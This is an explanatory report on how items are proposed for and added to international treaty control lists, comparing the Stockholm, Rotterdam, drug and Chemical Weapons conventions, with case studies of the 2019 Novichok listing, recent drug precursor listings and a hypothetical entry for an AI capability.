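# Who may propose additions to international treaty control lists

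## How an item gets onto a treaty's control list

A control list is the part of a treaty that names the chemicals, drugs or other items the treaty controls. Its formal name is annex, schedule or table, depending on the treaty. The main text sets out what governments must do about the listed items, such as license manufacturers or restrict exports. New items keep appearing, so treaties of this kind usually have a standing procedure for adding them. The legal power to start that procedure is the right of initiative. Some treaties give it only to their parties, meaning the states (and regional organisations such as the European Union) that have accepted the treaty's obligations. Others also give it to an international organisation or a private body.

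The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) defines a drug as any substance in its Schedules I and II, and its articles on licensing, trade and possession apply to "drugs". When a substance is added to Schedule I, every party must therefore limit the substance's manufacture, trade and possession to medical and scientific purposes, without any change to the wording of the articles.

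Listing an item usually also involves deciding which controls apply to it. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), which covers toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances, has one annex for chemicals that parties must eliminate, another for chemicals they must restrict, and a third for unintended by-products. Entries can also carry exemptions. The insecticide lindane is in the elimination annex, but parties may still register to use it as a second-line treatment for head lice and scabies.

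### Why the detail sits in a list

Treaty drafters put changeable detail in a list because changing the main text is slow and may never finish. Under the Stockholm Convention, an amendment to the main text takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. A new chemical in Annex A, B or C takes effect one year after the parties receive formal notice of it, for every party that has not refused in writing. The vote is the same in both cases: consensus if possible, three quarters of those voting if not. What differs is the meaning of silence afterwards. A government that does nothing stays outside a main-text amendment, whereas a government that does nothing about a new chemical has accepted it. (A party can reverse this for itself by declaring, when it joins, that new listings will bind it only once it ratifies them.)

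The gap between amending a treaty's main text and changing its lists is wider in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article XV, a main-text amendment needs a third of the states parties to support discussing it, then a special conference at which a majority of all parties vote yes and none votes no, then ratification by every state that voted yes. A change to the lists of chemicals can go through without a conference. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's permanent staff, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the states parties have another 90 days to object. If the council favours the change and no state objects, it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. These periods add up to about 14 months.

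Some annex provisions are harder to change. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes some of the rules on confidentiality and on inspections that one state demands of another from the simplified procedure for changing annexes. Annexes D, E and F of the Stockholm Convention contain the criteria and information requirements for judging a proposed chemical. The parties can amend these annexes only by consensus, so changing the criteria is harder than adding a chemical that meets them.

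### From proposal to entry into force

The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*, an outline for the public, divides the procedure into five steps, from a party's submission to the final decision. Other treaties follow much the same sequence, but omit some steps and assign others to different bodies.

The process of adding an item begins with a proposal, which must include supporting evidence. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's guide *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), the evidence for a drug should include its chemical formula, its known name and supporting material such as statistics, research results or clinical data. Some treaties also require a minimum number of supporters before a proposal can proceed. Under the International Labour Organization's *Maritime Labour Convention* (2006), a government that wants to change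 the treaty's detailed Code of standards needs the support of either five governments that have ratified the convention or the shipowners' or seafarers' representatives.

Unusually, the Rotterdam Convention, which lets countries refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals, can start the process of listing a chemical without anyone requesting it. Under the treaty text (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014), a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home must report this within 90 days of the ban taking effect. Once the secretariat holds valid reports on the same chemical from two of the treaty's regions, it must send them to the expert committee. A single country therefore cannot obtain a listing by this route, however strong its evidence.

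Next, under the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions, the secretariat (the permanent staff that serves a treaty) checks the dossier against a list of required information and forwards it only if it is complete. The quality of the evidence is assessed later. The drug conventions have no such check. The UN Secretary-General must pass on every notification and may add any information he considers relevant.

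Expert assessment usually takes the longest. Under the Stockholm Convention, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee assesses a chemical in three rounds. It first checks the chemical against the screening criteria. It then writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical's long-distance spread through the environment is likely to cause enough harm that "global action is warranted". The committee may not stop a proposal just because full scientific certainty is lacking. Finally, it weighs possible control measures and their social and economic effects. All parties and observers may submit information in the second and third rounds.

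Assessors under other treaties answer different questions. Under the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), which covers substances such as amphetamines, the World Health Organization (WHO) considers whether a substance can cause dependence and disturb the mind, or resembles a listed substance in its abuse and ill effects. It also considers whether abuse of the substance is, or is likely to become, a public health problem that justifies international control. The *United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances* (1988) lists the ingredients of illegal drugs, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. The assessor is the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), thirteen experts elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The INCB must consider how widely industry relies on the substance and how easily both industry and traffickers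 could switch to another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General evaluates how the change would affect the treaty and its operation, and the procedure includes no scientific committee.

Under the 1961 convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, may order all parties to treat a newly notified substance as a Schedule I drug while WHO is still studying it. Starting the procedure can therefore have legal effects before any final vote.

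The assessor then makes a recommendation, and treaties vary greatly in how far it binds the decision-makers. The 1961 convention has a closed rule. UNODC explains that the commission can only accept or reject the change that WHO recommends. The 1971 convention is close to an open rule, which also lets decision-makers amend the proposal. The commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it may weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors against them, choose a different schedule, or list a substance that WHO advised against listing.

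States make the decision under all of these treaties except the Maritime Labour Convention, where employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments. Often the deciding body is the conference of the parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined the treaty. For drugs it is the commission, and the voting rules depend on the convention. Under the 1961 convention, a listing needs a simple majority of the members voting yes or no, so abstentions do not count. Under the 1971 and 1988 conventions, it needs yes votes from 36 of the 53 members, so it fails if 18 members vote no, abstain or stay away.

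Entry into force is the last step. A decision under the 1961 convention binds each party on the day it receives the notice. The delay is 180 days under the 1971 and 1988 conventions and a year under the Stockholm Convention. The 1971 convention also allows a party to cite "exceptional circumstances" and apply less than the full controls to a new substance, but the party must still apply a minimum, including licences for manufacture and trade. A party to any of the three drug conventions can ask the Economic and Social Council to review a listing, which stays in effect during the review.

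### Four powers, and who holds them

The procedure for adding an item to a treaty's control list involves at least four separate powers: to start the procedure, to assess the item, to block its progress, and to decide whether to add it. One body can hold one or several of these powers.

WHO's position under the 1961 convention is the strongest that any non-state body has in the drug treaties. It can start the procedure for adding a substance, and it assesses the substance. It can also block the addition, because the commission cannot add a substance that WHO has not recommended. However, the commission makes the final decision and can reject WHO's recommendation. Under the 1971 convention, WHO can still start the procedure and assess the substance, but it cannot block the addition.

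Stockholm's expert committee cannot formally put a chemical on its own agenda unless a party has proposed it, even if the committee's members learn that the chemical is dangerous. Once a party has proposed a chemical, however, the committee can set the proposal aside. This makes the committee a gatekeeper, an actor that can stop a matter from reaching those who decide. The party may resubmit the proposal, and if the committee sets it aside again, the party may take the dispute to the conference of the parties, which can order the review to continue. The secretariat is a much weaker gatekeeper, since a party whose dossier is incomplete can supply what is missing and try again.

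One state cannot block a change just by objecting or opting out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state objects to a change that the Executive Council has endorsed, the decision moves to the conference. Under the Stockholm Convention, a chemical stays on the list for all other parties when one party opts out of the listing.

The table shows who holds three of the powers. It has no column for blocking because blocking is so often a by-product of the other powers. UNESCO's convention against doping in sport has annexes that follow the lists of the World Anti-Doping Agency, a foundation funded jointly by governments and the sports movement. The Maritime Labour Convention's Code contains working and living standards for seafarers rather than named items, but it functions like an annex because it holds the detail and is easier to amend than the articles.

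| Treaty | Who may start | Who assesses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | Conference of the parties |
| Rotterdam Convention | National bans notified from two regions, or a proposal by a developing country or one with an economy in transition for a hazardous pesticide formulation | Chemical Review Committee | Conference of the parties |
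| 1961 drug convention | A party or WHO | WHO | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which may only accept or reject |
| 1971 drug convention | A party or WHO | WHO | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 1988 drug convention | A party or the INCB | INCB | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any State Party and nobody else | Director-General, then Executive Council | States parties by not objecting; otherwise their conference |
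| UNESCO anti-doping convention (annexes) | World Anti-Doping Agency | No separate assessor | Conference of the parties; a change passes unless two thirds object |
| Maritime Labour Convention (Code) | Governments, shipowners' group or seafarers' group | Special committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers | International Labour Conference, unless enough ratifying states then object |

### What a listing of an AI capability would be

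An AI capability listing would be an entry in a treaty's control list that names something an AI system can do. An invented example might read: "Any AI system that, without human help after the first instruction, finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used software and writes working code to exploit it, in at least 20 of 100 trials on the reference test." The entry would cover every system that reaches the threshold, including systems built after the parties adopted it. If the list named specific models instead, the parties would have to add an entry with almost every release.

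Most entries on existing lists are easier to identify than AI capabilities. The Stockholm annex lists the pesticide aldrin by its standard chemical registry number, 309-00-2, and a competent laboratory in any country can determine whether a sample contains it. Whether testers find a capability in an AI system depends on the test, the tools they give the system and how hard they try to elicit the capability.

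A control list can accommodate some of this. The Stockholm Convention's entry for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a family of industrial chemicals, defines them as straight chains of 10 to 13 carbon atoms, with chlorine making up more than 48 per cent of the weight. The invented AI entry also combines a description with a number, but it depends on a reference test, which somebody would have to write, keep secret from developers and replace as systems improved. Like lindane's entry, it would probably also need exemptions, for instance for companies that look for flaws in their own software to repair them.

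No treaty in force appears to contain a list of AI capabilities. The treaties in the table deal only with chemicals, drugs, doping and work at sea.

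## The case for letting only states propose

Under the Stockholm Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a party can start the procedure for adding a chemical. No scholar or government appears to have published a full defence of this rule, but most of the argument for it can be drawn from the two treaties and how governments have used them. The Novichok nerve agents are the hardest test of that argument. They joined the Chemical Weapons Convention's list in 2020, almost thirty years after newspapers first reported on them, though any member state could have proposed them at any time since the treaty took effect in 1997.

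### Consent, cost and reputation

The argument starts from consent. Article 2 of the treaty, in the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2020), defines a party as a state or regional organisation that "has consented to be bound". A government that joins knows that the list will grow, and it accepts in advance a procedure for extending it. Part of what it accepts is that every request will come from another government with the same duties. A party that proposes a ban on a pesticide will itself have to stop making and using the pesticide, track down its own stockpiles and report to the conference on what it has done. The members of a scientific committee would bear none of those costs. (The reciprocity is looser in practice, since a state can propose a chemical that it has already banned or never made.)

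The point has more force under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a party cannot opt out of a new listing. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, told governments in the *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) that the listings they had just adopted would take effect for all of them without ratification. Because silence counts as approval of a change that the Executive Council favours, each of the 193 member states has to study every proposal in time to object, or else accept new duties by default. That is a reason to be careful about who may propose changes, but it is weaker than the reason for leaving the final decision to states, since a single objection is enough to stop silent approval.

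The new duties can be heavy. Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's three lists, holds chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), if an undeclared facility was already working on the newly listed chemicals and planned to continue in 2021, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020 and accept an inspection as soon as possible afterwards. The government then had to report past and planned work to the OPCW every year and notify it of any transfer to another country. Every government also had to check whether its laws needed changing. Ministers, unlike international officials, have to defend such burdens to parliaments and companies.

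Governments can also weigh security against commerce, which chemists and inspectors have no mandate to do. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that the US Department of Commerce asked for public comments on how the proposed Novichok listings would affect commercial activities. The request came in August 2019, before the decision but ten months after the United States had co-sponsored one of the proposals, so governments may not need the sole right to propose in order to weigh these interests. Under the Stockholm Convention, likewise, proposers submit mainly scientific data, and reviewers consider social and economic effects only in the last round.

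Defenders of the rule can also argue that requiring a state's signature filters out weak proposals. A ministry usually has to persuade other ministries before it can submit a proposal in the country's name, and it will later need the votes of governments that remember how sound its last proposal was. A private petitioner risks less by submitting a weak proposal. This argument is plausible, but the Novichok case only partly supports it.

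Perhaps the best argument is that proposing listings could compromise the secretariat's neutrality. Staff who propose a listing and then evaluate it are judging their own work, and some governments already watch the limits of the OPCW's role closely. In *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, McLeish describes a quarrel over a team the parties created in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia said the decision went "far beyond the framework of the Convention". Iran complained that it had "diverted the Organisation from its very technical nature". The quarrel spread to the OPCW's 2020 budget, which 19 states voted against. These complaints were about assigning blame for attacks, not proposing chemicals, but a secretariat that chose which weapons to propose would probably meet the same objection, above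 all if a member state was accused of using them.

### How a proposal moves under Stockholm's Article 8

Article 8 lets any single party propose a chemical, with no minimum number of supporters. The dossier has to cover the chemical's identity, how long it persists, whether it builds up in living things, how far it travels and what harm it does. Other parties may help to write it, and so may the secretariat. A small environment ministry can therefore borrow expertise, and the secretariat's staff can draft much of a proposal that they have no power to submit. (How many governments use the right is a separate matter.)

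After the secretariat checks that a proposal is complete, the review committee applies the screening criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", in the treaty's words. Once a chemical has passed, observers may send information, including industry associations and environmental groups.

If a proposal fails the screening, any party may resubmit it and add its concerns and its reasons for seeking reconsideration. If the committee refuses again and the party challenges the decision, the conference must consider the matter at its next session.

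A chemical can also pass the screening but fail at the next stage, when the committee has written a risk profile and sees no need for global action. The appeal at this stage takes longer, as a party can ask the conference to have the committee collect more information for up to a year. The committee then reconsiders the chemical, with a priority that the conference sets. If the committee rejects the proposal again, the party can challenge the decision before the conference. When a proposal clears every stage, the conference must take due account of the committee's recommendation but need not follow it.

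Experts can delay a state's proposal, but they cannot block it if the conference wants to go ahead. Outsiders can submit evidence to the committee at nearly every stage after the first, so the states-only rule excludes less information than it might seem to. However, an environmental group that wants the committee to consider a new chemical has to find a government willing to propose it.

### How a proposal moves under Article XV

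The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on deadlines instead of the appeals used in the Stockholm Convention. Under Article XV, the Director-General must promptly pass a state's text and supporting information to all states parties and the Executive Council. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate it, and the council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. The states then have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object to it.

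A single state's objection can stop a change that the council favours from being approved by default, or reopen one that the council has turned down. In either case the conference decides at its next session, by two thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus.

The Director-General evaluates every proposal and may add information of his own, but he can neither submit a proposal nor hold one back. The treaty has no completeness check like the Stockholm Convention's and no committee that can set a proposal aside. A single state can therefore oblige all the others to take a position within about six months. Governments have some reason to reserve such a strong right for the states that will be bound by the result.

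### The Novichok listing

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, one of them poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. McLeish's *The Skripal case* recounts what followed. Britain blamed Russia and later charged two Russian nationals, whom it described as military intelligence officers. Russia denied any part in the attack. An OPCW team took samples in Salisbury that March, and the laboratories it used confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. At the end of June, the same agent, in a discarded perfume bottle, poisoned Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess died on 8 July.

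The chemical used in the attack was not on any of the treaty's schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the fullest account of how governments responded. Kelle was a senior policy officer at the OPCW at the time. On 4 April 2018, Guatemala asked the secretariat to tell the member states whether the attack might call for the Article XV procedure. Two weeks later, Italy wanted the secretariat to propose the necessary measures together with industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a decision on changing the schedules. Kelle observes that these governments had not fully grasped that one of them would have to request the change.

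The Director-General did what he could, asking all member states on 2 May for information on new types of nerve agent and asking the Scientific Advisory Board for a report. The board delivered it in early July and recommended that the OPCW consider whether the schedules needed changing. Three months later, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal to add two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia followed at the end of November with a package of five groups of chemicals.

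| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | End of November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt of the proposal | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt of the proposal | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection by a state | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
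| Decision of the conference | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted without the fifth group |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, but Russia dissociated itself from the decision. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, no council member had done that before. The Russian ambassador complained that the secretariat had ignored more than 300 pages of Russian material on several hundred compounds, and called the initiative politically motivated.

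The first two of the five groups of chemicals in Russia's package overlapped with the joint proposal. The third was one further Novichok agent, and the fourth was the carbamates, an unrelated class of chemicals that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponised. Britain had no substantive objection to these four groups, but the secretariat judged that the fifth did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted the five as a package, the council rejected them all. Canada's ambassador said afterwards that her government had shown Russia a path to consensus, and that Russia "chose to proceed with a decision that it knew would fail". The Russian ambassador blamed the United States and its allies, and accused them of researching prohibited chemicals themselves.

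Russia then objected to the decision on the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry as calling the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Part of the complaint was that one of the chemicals in it was only "theoretical". The complaint had some basis. The joint proposal defined its two families so broadly that Kelle puts the number of possible molecules at about 300 billion or more, and its specific examples had not appeared in the open literature on Novichok agents. The breadth was also a strength, because it made it harder for a weapon-maker to escape the list by slightly altering a molecule.

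On 30 April 2019 Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted on separate decisions. The four governments still held consultations, and the secretariat took part, according to the conference's decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). In September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. Three days later it asked the conference to treat the rest of its proposal and the joint proposal as "a package" in the OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019). On 27 November the conference adopted both by consensus, with one stroke of the gavel. These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997.

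This case somewhat weakens the idea that requiring a state's signature filters out weak proposals. Russia proposed a group of chemicals that did not qualify, and it took the Director-General's evaluation and the council's vote to screen it out. The other four groups in its proposal did qualify, even though Russia submitted them during a dispute about its own conduct and may well have had tactical motives.

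The case better supports two other parts of the argument. Russia could drop its fifth group to win support for the rest because the proposal was its own, whereas an expert body would have had no comparable authority to bargain. It probably also helped that the secretariat had proposed nothing itself. Russia had accused the secretariat of ignoring evidence, yet it eventually withdrew the one group that the secretariat had found inadequate. It seems less likely that Russia would have done so if the secretariat had written the rival proposal.

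### Why no state moved sooner

Articles about the agents appeared in the press in 1991 and 1992, and again in 1997, when the US Senate was debating whether to ratify the treaty. In 2009 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published a book that gave chemical structures. Yet no state proposed listing the agents until 2018.

Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments kept the agents out of the original treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods and did not want to publicise a new class of nerve agent. That reluctance seems to have continued after Mirzayanov's book was published. Moon of Alabama (2018), an anonymous and partisan blog, reproduces what it presents as leaked State Department guidance from April 2009 for US delegates to the Australia Group, an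 informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on weapons materials. If the guidance is genuine, one of the delegates' five objectives was to "avoid any substantive discussion" of the book.

The OPCW's own Scientific Advisory Board discussed the agents in 2011. In its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to assess them. It had much the same problem in 2018. The published structures contradicted one another, and the board could not verify that any of them belonged to the agents the Soviet Union had developed.

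Defenders of the states-only rule can reasonably reply that states delayed by choice. Any member state could have proposed the agents at any time after 1997. The states that knew enough to do so decided that it was unwise, and they were in a position to know things about the risk that outsiders did not. Under Article XV, the Director-General must send every proposal to all member states, so a state that proposes a secret weapon discloses it, at least in outline, to 192 other governments.

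This reason still held after Mirzayanov's book made the structures public, because readers could not tell which of the conflicting accounts were right, and an official proposal would have helped them to. That happened in 2018 and 2019, when diplomats supporting the joint proposal said that one of its families contained the Salisbury agent. Kelle notes that fears of proliferation came up often in the OPCW's discussions in those years. Scientists have since published much more about the agents, including on detection and decontamination, though the poisonings alone would probably have prompted much of that work.

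The harm from waiting was also limited. The treaty counts any toxic chemical intended to kill or harm people as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so using a Novichok agent was illegal all along. But the parties went without declarations and routine inspections of facilities that worked with the agents, and without a ready means of detection. The advisory board had warned in 2012 that inspectors could not test for unlisted toxic chemicals without sending samples to outside laboratories, which it called a weakness.

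This reply is limited because the judgement belonged to a few governments, whose reasons were not all about public safety. Protecting an intelligence source primarily benefits the state that runs it. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet programme, denied that the work had ever taken place. Most other members had the same legal right to propose but could barely use it, because they had little to put in a dossier except newspaper reports and a disputed book.

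A wider right to propose additions would almost certainly not have helped before 2018. The advisory board lacked the evidence for an assessment, let alone a proposal, and the governments that had the evidence did not want to share it. Even after the poisoning, when the Director-General asked every member state for information, only Russia publicly acknowledged having replied. It sent copies of publications and patents that it had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents.

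The rule delayed the 2018 proposal by about three months. Three governments wanted the secretariat to act in April, and the proposal came in October, but much of that time went on gathering evidence. A Director-General with the power to propose could hardly have used it before the advisory board reported in July. Russia's objection caused a longer delay. Without it, the joint proposal would have taken effect around October 2019 instead of June 2020. Such a delay can help a state with something to declare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018 Russia announced the demolition of the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. If the work was finished before the listing took effect, Russia would not have to declare the site.

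The states-only position is harder to defend on the completeness of the list. In April 2020, before the new entries took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz published an article urging the parties to add further families of Novichok agents and carbamates. As independent scholars, they could not formally propose the additions themselves. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. It is not clear that the additions Costanzi and Koblentz wanted would have covered it.

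## The case for letting a scientific or expert body propose

The governments that knew most about the Novichok agents had reasons to keep quiet about them, and governments without those reasons had little evidence to support a proposal. An expert body with its own right to propose additions could fill that kind of gap. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity have no national industry to protect, and they can describe a hazard without one government having to accuse another. They may also notice it sooner, because they see reports from many countries. A listing needs only one willing proposer, so it helps to have one whose reasons for silence differ from those of governments, even if experts are no wiser than ministries.

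Experts cannot propose additions they lack information about, and the OPCW's scientific advisers knew too little about the Novichok agents to assess them. But the UN drug conventions have let expert bodies propose additions for decades, and their record provides a way to test the argument.

### Who holds the right under the drug conventions

WHO (under the 1961 and 1971 conventions) and the INCB (under the 1988 convention) can propose additions, as can the parties. The wording makes this closer to a duty than a right. Under Article 12 of the 1988 convention, as quoted in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2024), a party or the INCB that "has information which in its opinion may require the inclusion" of a chemical "shall notify" the Secretary-General. The two older conventions use much the same wording for parties and WHO. Because the test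 is "in its opinion", each can decide that a substance does not need controls, but none may stay silent just because a proposal would be awkward. Nobody enforces this duty, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits states to make proposals but does not require them to.

The INCB's thirteen members themselves hold the right to propose a listing, and they decide together whether to use it. Ten of them come from names put forward by governments and three from a list drawn up by WHO.

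The right to propose belongs to WHO as an organisation, and its scientists only advise. Under draft guidance that WHO (2009) put to its Executive Board, the Director-General receives notifications and makes recommendations on WHO's behalf, with advice from the Expert Committee on Drug Dependence. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members, decides how many to invite and sets the meeting date. According to WHO's question-and-answer page, *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025), the committee has no standing membership, and those who serve on it are unpaid and do not represent governments. Their recommendations therefore pass through an official whom governments elect and whose budget governments fund.

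That dependence has mattered at least once. In *The World Health Organization coca review*, Jelsma (2026) recounts that a three-year WHO research project concluded in 1995 that traditional use of coca leaf "appears to have no negative health effects". The United States threatened to cut its funding to WHO, and the study was never published. Jelsma works at the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group that has long criticised drug prohibition. The episode concerned a research report, not a proposal to list anything, but a government could presumably use the same kind of threat to discourage a notification. The INCB looks somewhat better protected, because its members don't have to go through a chief executive to reach the commission.

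### How a substance reaches WHO's committee

The committee can recommend controls on a substance only after a critical review, which is WHO's full assessment. The 2009 draft describes four ways to start one. A party can notify the Secretary-General, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can ask for a review, or the committee can call for one itself after a shorter pre-review. WHO can also act on information that a substance is made clandestinely, poses an especially serious risk to public health and society, and has no therapeutic use that any party recognises.

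On this last route, it does not matter who supplies the information. Under the draft, WHO's staff are to collect data routinely from the scientific literature, national health and drug authorities, universities, non-governmental organisations and other competent sources. If a party later confirms that doctors use the substance, the case returns to a pre-review, which gives medicines some protection.

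A pre-review is also easy to start. WHO's staff, any single member of the committee, or an organisation invited to the meeting (such as UNODC, the INCB or a non-governmental organisation in official relations with WHO) can propose one. An individual scientist can thus put a drug on the committee's agenda, which no member of the Stockholm Convention's review committee can do for a chemical. Under the draft, companies may submit data and ask for an information meeting beforehand, and their scientists may advise working groups but do not attend the committee itself. Two further experts review each report before the committee sees it.

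In practice, WHO seems to rely heavily on the route that needs no government. All eight substances on the October 2024 agenda arrived that way, according to WHO's *47th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents*, which repeats the draft's wording almost exactly. One of them was carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant that the same page lists under "Medicine", so WHO may be applying the condition about therapeutic use rather loosely.

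The committee is rarely the first to spot a new drug. Since 2013, UNODC has run an early-warning system that gathers reports of new psychoactive substances from around the world and passes its analysis to WHO, which uses it to decide what to review. By March 2026 the system had recorded 1,444 substances, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026). WHO selects from what others have found and has the legal power to act on it.

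### Who started recent listings

The table gives 25 additions since 2017, but it leaves out eleven other precursors (ingredients for making drugs) that the INCB recommended, and the drugs that the commission listed before 2025.

| Year of decision | What the commission listed | Convention | Who started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 fentanyl precursors | 1988 | United States |
| 2022 | 3 fentanyl precursors | 1988 | United States |
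| 2024 | 2 fentanyl precursors | 1988 | United States |
| 2024 | 9 amphetamine precursors | 1988 | INCB |
| 2025 | 5 new psychoactive substances and 1 medicine | 1961 and 1971 | WHO |
| 2026 | 2 synthetic opioids and 1 synthetic cannabinoid | 1961 and 1971 | WHO |

Expert bodies started 18 of the 25 proposals, and the United States started the other seven. All seven concerned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing large numbers of Americans. The Partnership for Drug-Free Kids' *United States Asks United Nations to Help Control Fentanyl Ingredients* reported that John Kerry, then Secretary of State, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the first two chemicals. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted unanimously to control them, according to IDPC's *The INCB and the scheduling of precursors at CND 2017* (2017).

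The next request, in the US State Department's *Letter from the Secretary of State of the United States of America* (2021), cited more than 93,000 overdose deaths in 2020. The third, in July 2023, cited 70,601 deaths in 2021 involving synthetic opioids other than methadone. The third request concerned two chemicals that American law already controlled, so listing them would mostly extend a burden American companies already had to other countries.

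States propose additions when the harm falls on them, they have the data, and the listing costs their own industry little. The case for letting expert bodies propose applies to hazards for which no government meets all three conditions.

The INCB's nine chemicals come closer to that description. The Board explains in its *Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board* (2023) that traffickers kept changing ingredients. The commission had listed three amphetamine precursors, in 2014, 2019 and 2020, and each time seizures of the listed chemical fell and substitutes appeared. By late 2022 authorities, mainly in Europe, were reporting more and larger seizures of P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and its methyl ester. In May 2023 the Board decided to start the procedure for both.

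It added seven more esters of the same acid that traffickers could easily switch to. No government had reported seizing any of them when the Board sent its notification on 16 June. One turned up that August. The other six had still not appeared when the Board completed its assessment in November, but they could be converted into the drug ingredient with the same equipment and processes.

This is probably the best evidence that an expert body can act before a problem develops. The 1988 convention's test is whether illicit manufacturers frequently use a chemical, and they plainly did not frequently use those six. The Board relied on a March 2022 resolution in which the commission had encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals domestically, so states had already signalled that they wanted to act before manufacturers switched to substitutes.

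The same document weakens the claim that experts act early. Authorities had known of incidents involving the acid since 2012, and the Board had published information about it since 2013, yet it took ten years to start a listing. The Board could reasonably say that the acid was not in frequent use for most of that time, but in that case the treaty's criteria determined the timing, not who proposed the listing.

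The Board also did not have to oppose an industry, because the nine chemicals have no known legitimate use beyond small amounts for research and laboratory analysis. None of the 55 governments that answered the UN's questionnaire objected. The opioids and the cannabinoid that WHO put forward for 2026 have no recognised medical use either. These listings show that expert bodies will propose controls on products with little or no legal market, but they are weak evidence that such bodies will do so for a profitable legal product, where governments would be most reluctant.

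### Coca leaf and the new opioids

At its meeting of 20–22 October 2025, the committee considered drugs that WHO had selected and a plant that a government had asked it to review.

WHO had selected two nitazene opioids, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and N-desethyl etonitazene, and the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA. Both opioids are linked to overdose deaths and have turned up in fake pharmaceutical tablets, according to WHO (2026). The committee recommended controls on all three drugs, and the commission agreed in March 2026. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) records that the opioid listings took effect on 29 May and the cannabinoid listing on 25 November, because the two conventions set different delays.

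UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026) dates the first reports of the opioids to 2021 and 2024, and that of the cannabinoid to 2015. Although WHO has the right to initiate proposals, its recommendation came two years after the first report of the newer opioid and eleven years after that of the cannabinoid.

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaf or brewed it as tea for thousands of years. The leaf contains a little cocaine, usually between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent, and the 1961 convention puts it in Schedule I together with cocaine. In June 2023 Bolivia asked for a critical review of the leaf, and Colombia endorsed the request a year later. Bolivia wanted looser controls rather than an addition to the schedules, but the procedure is the same.

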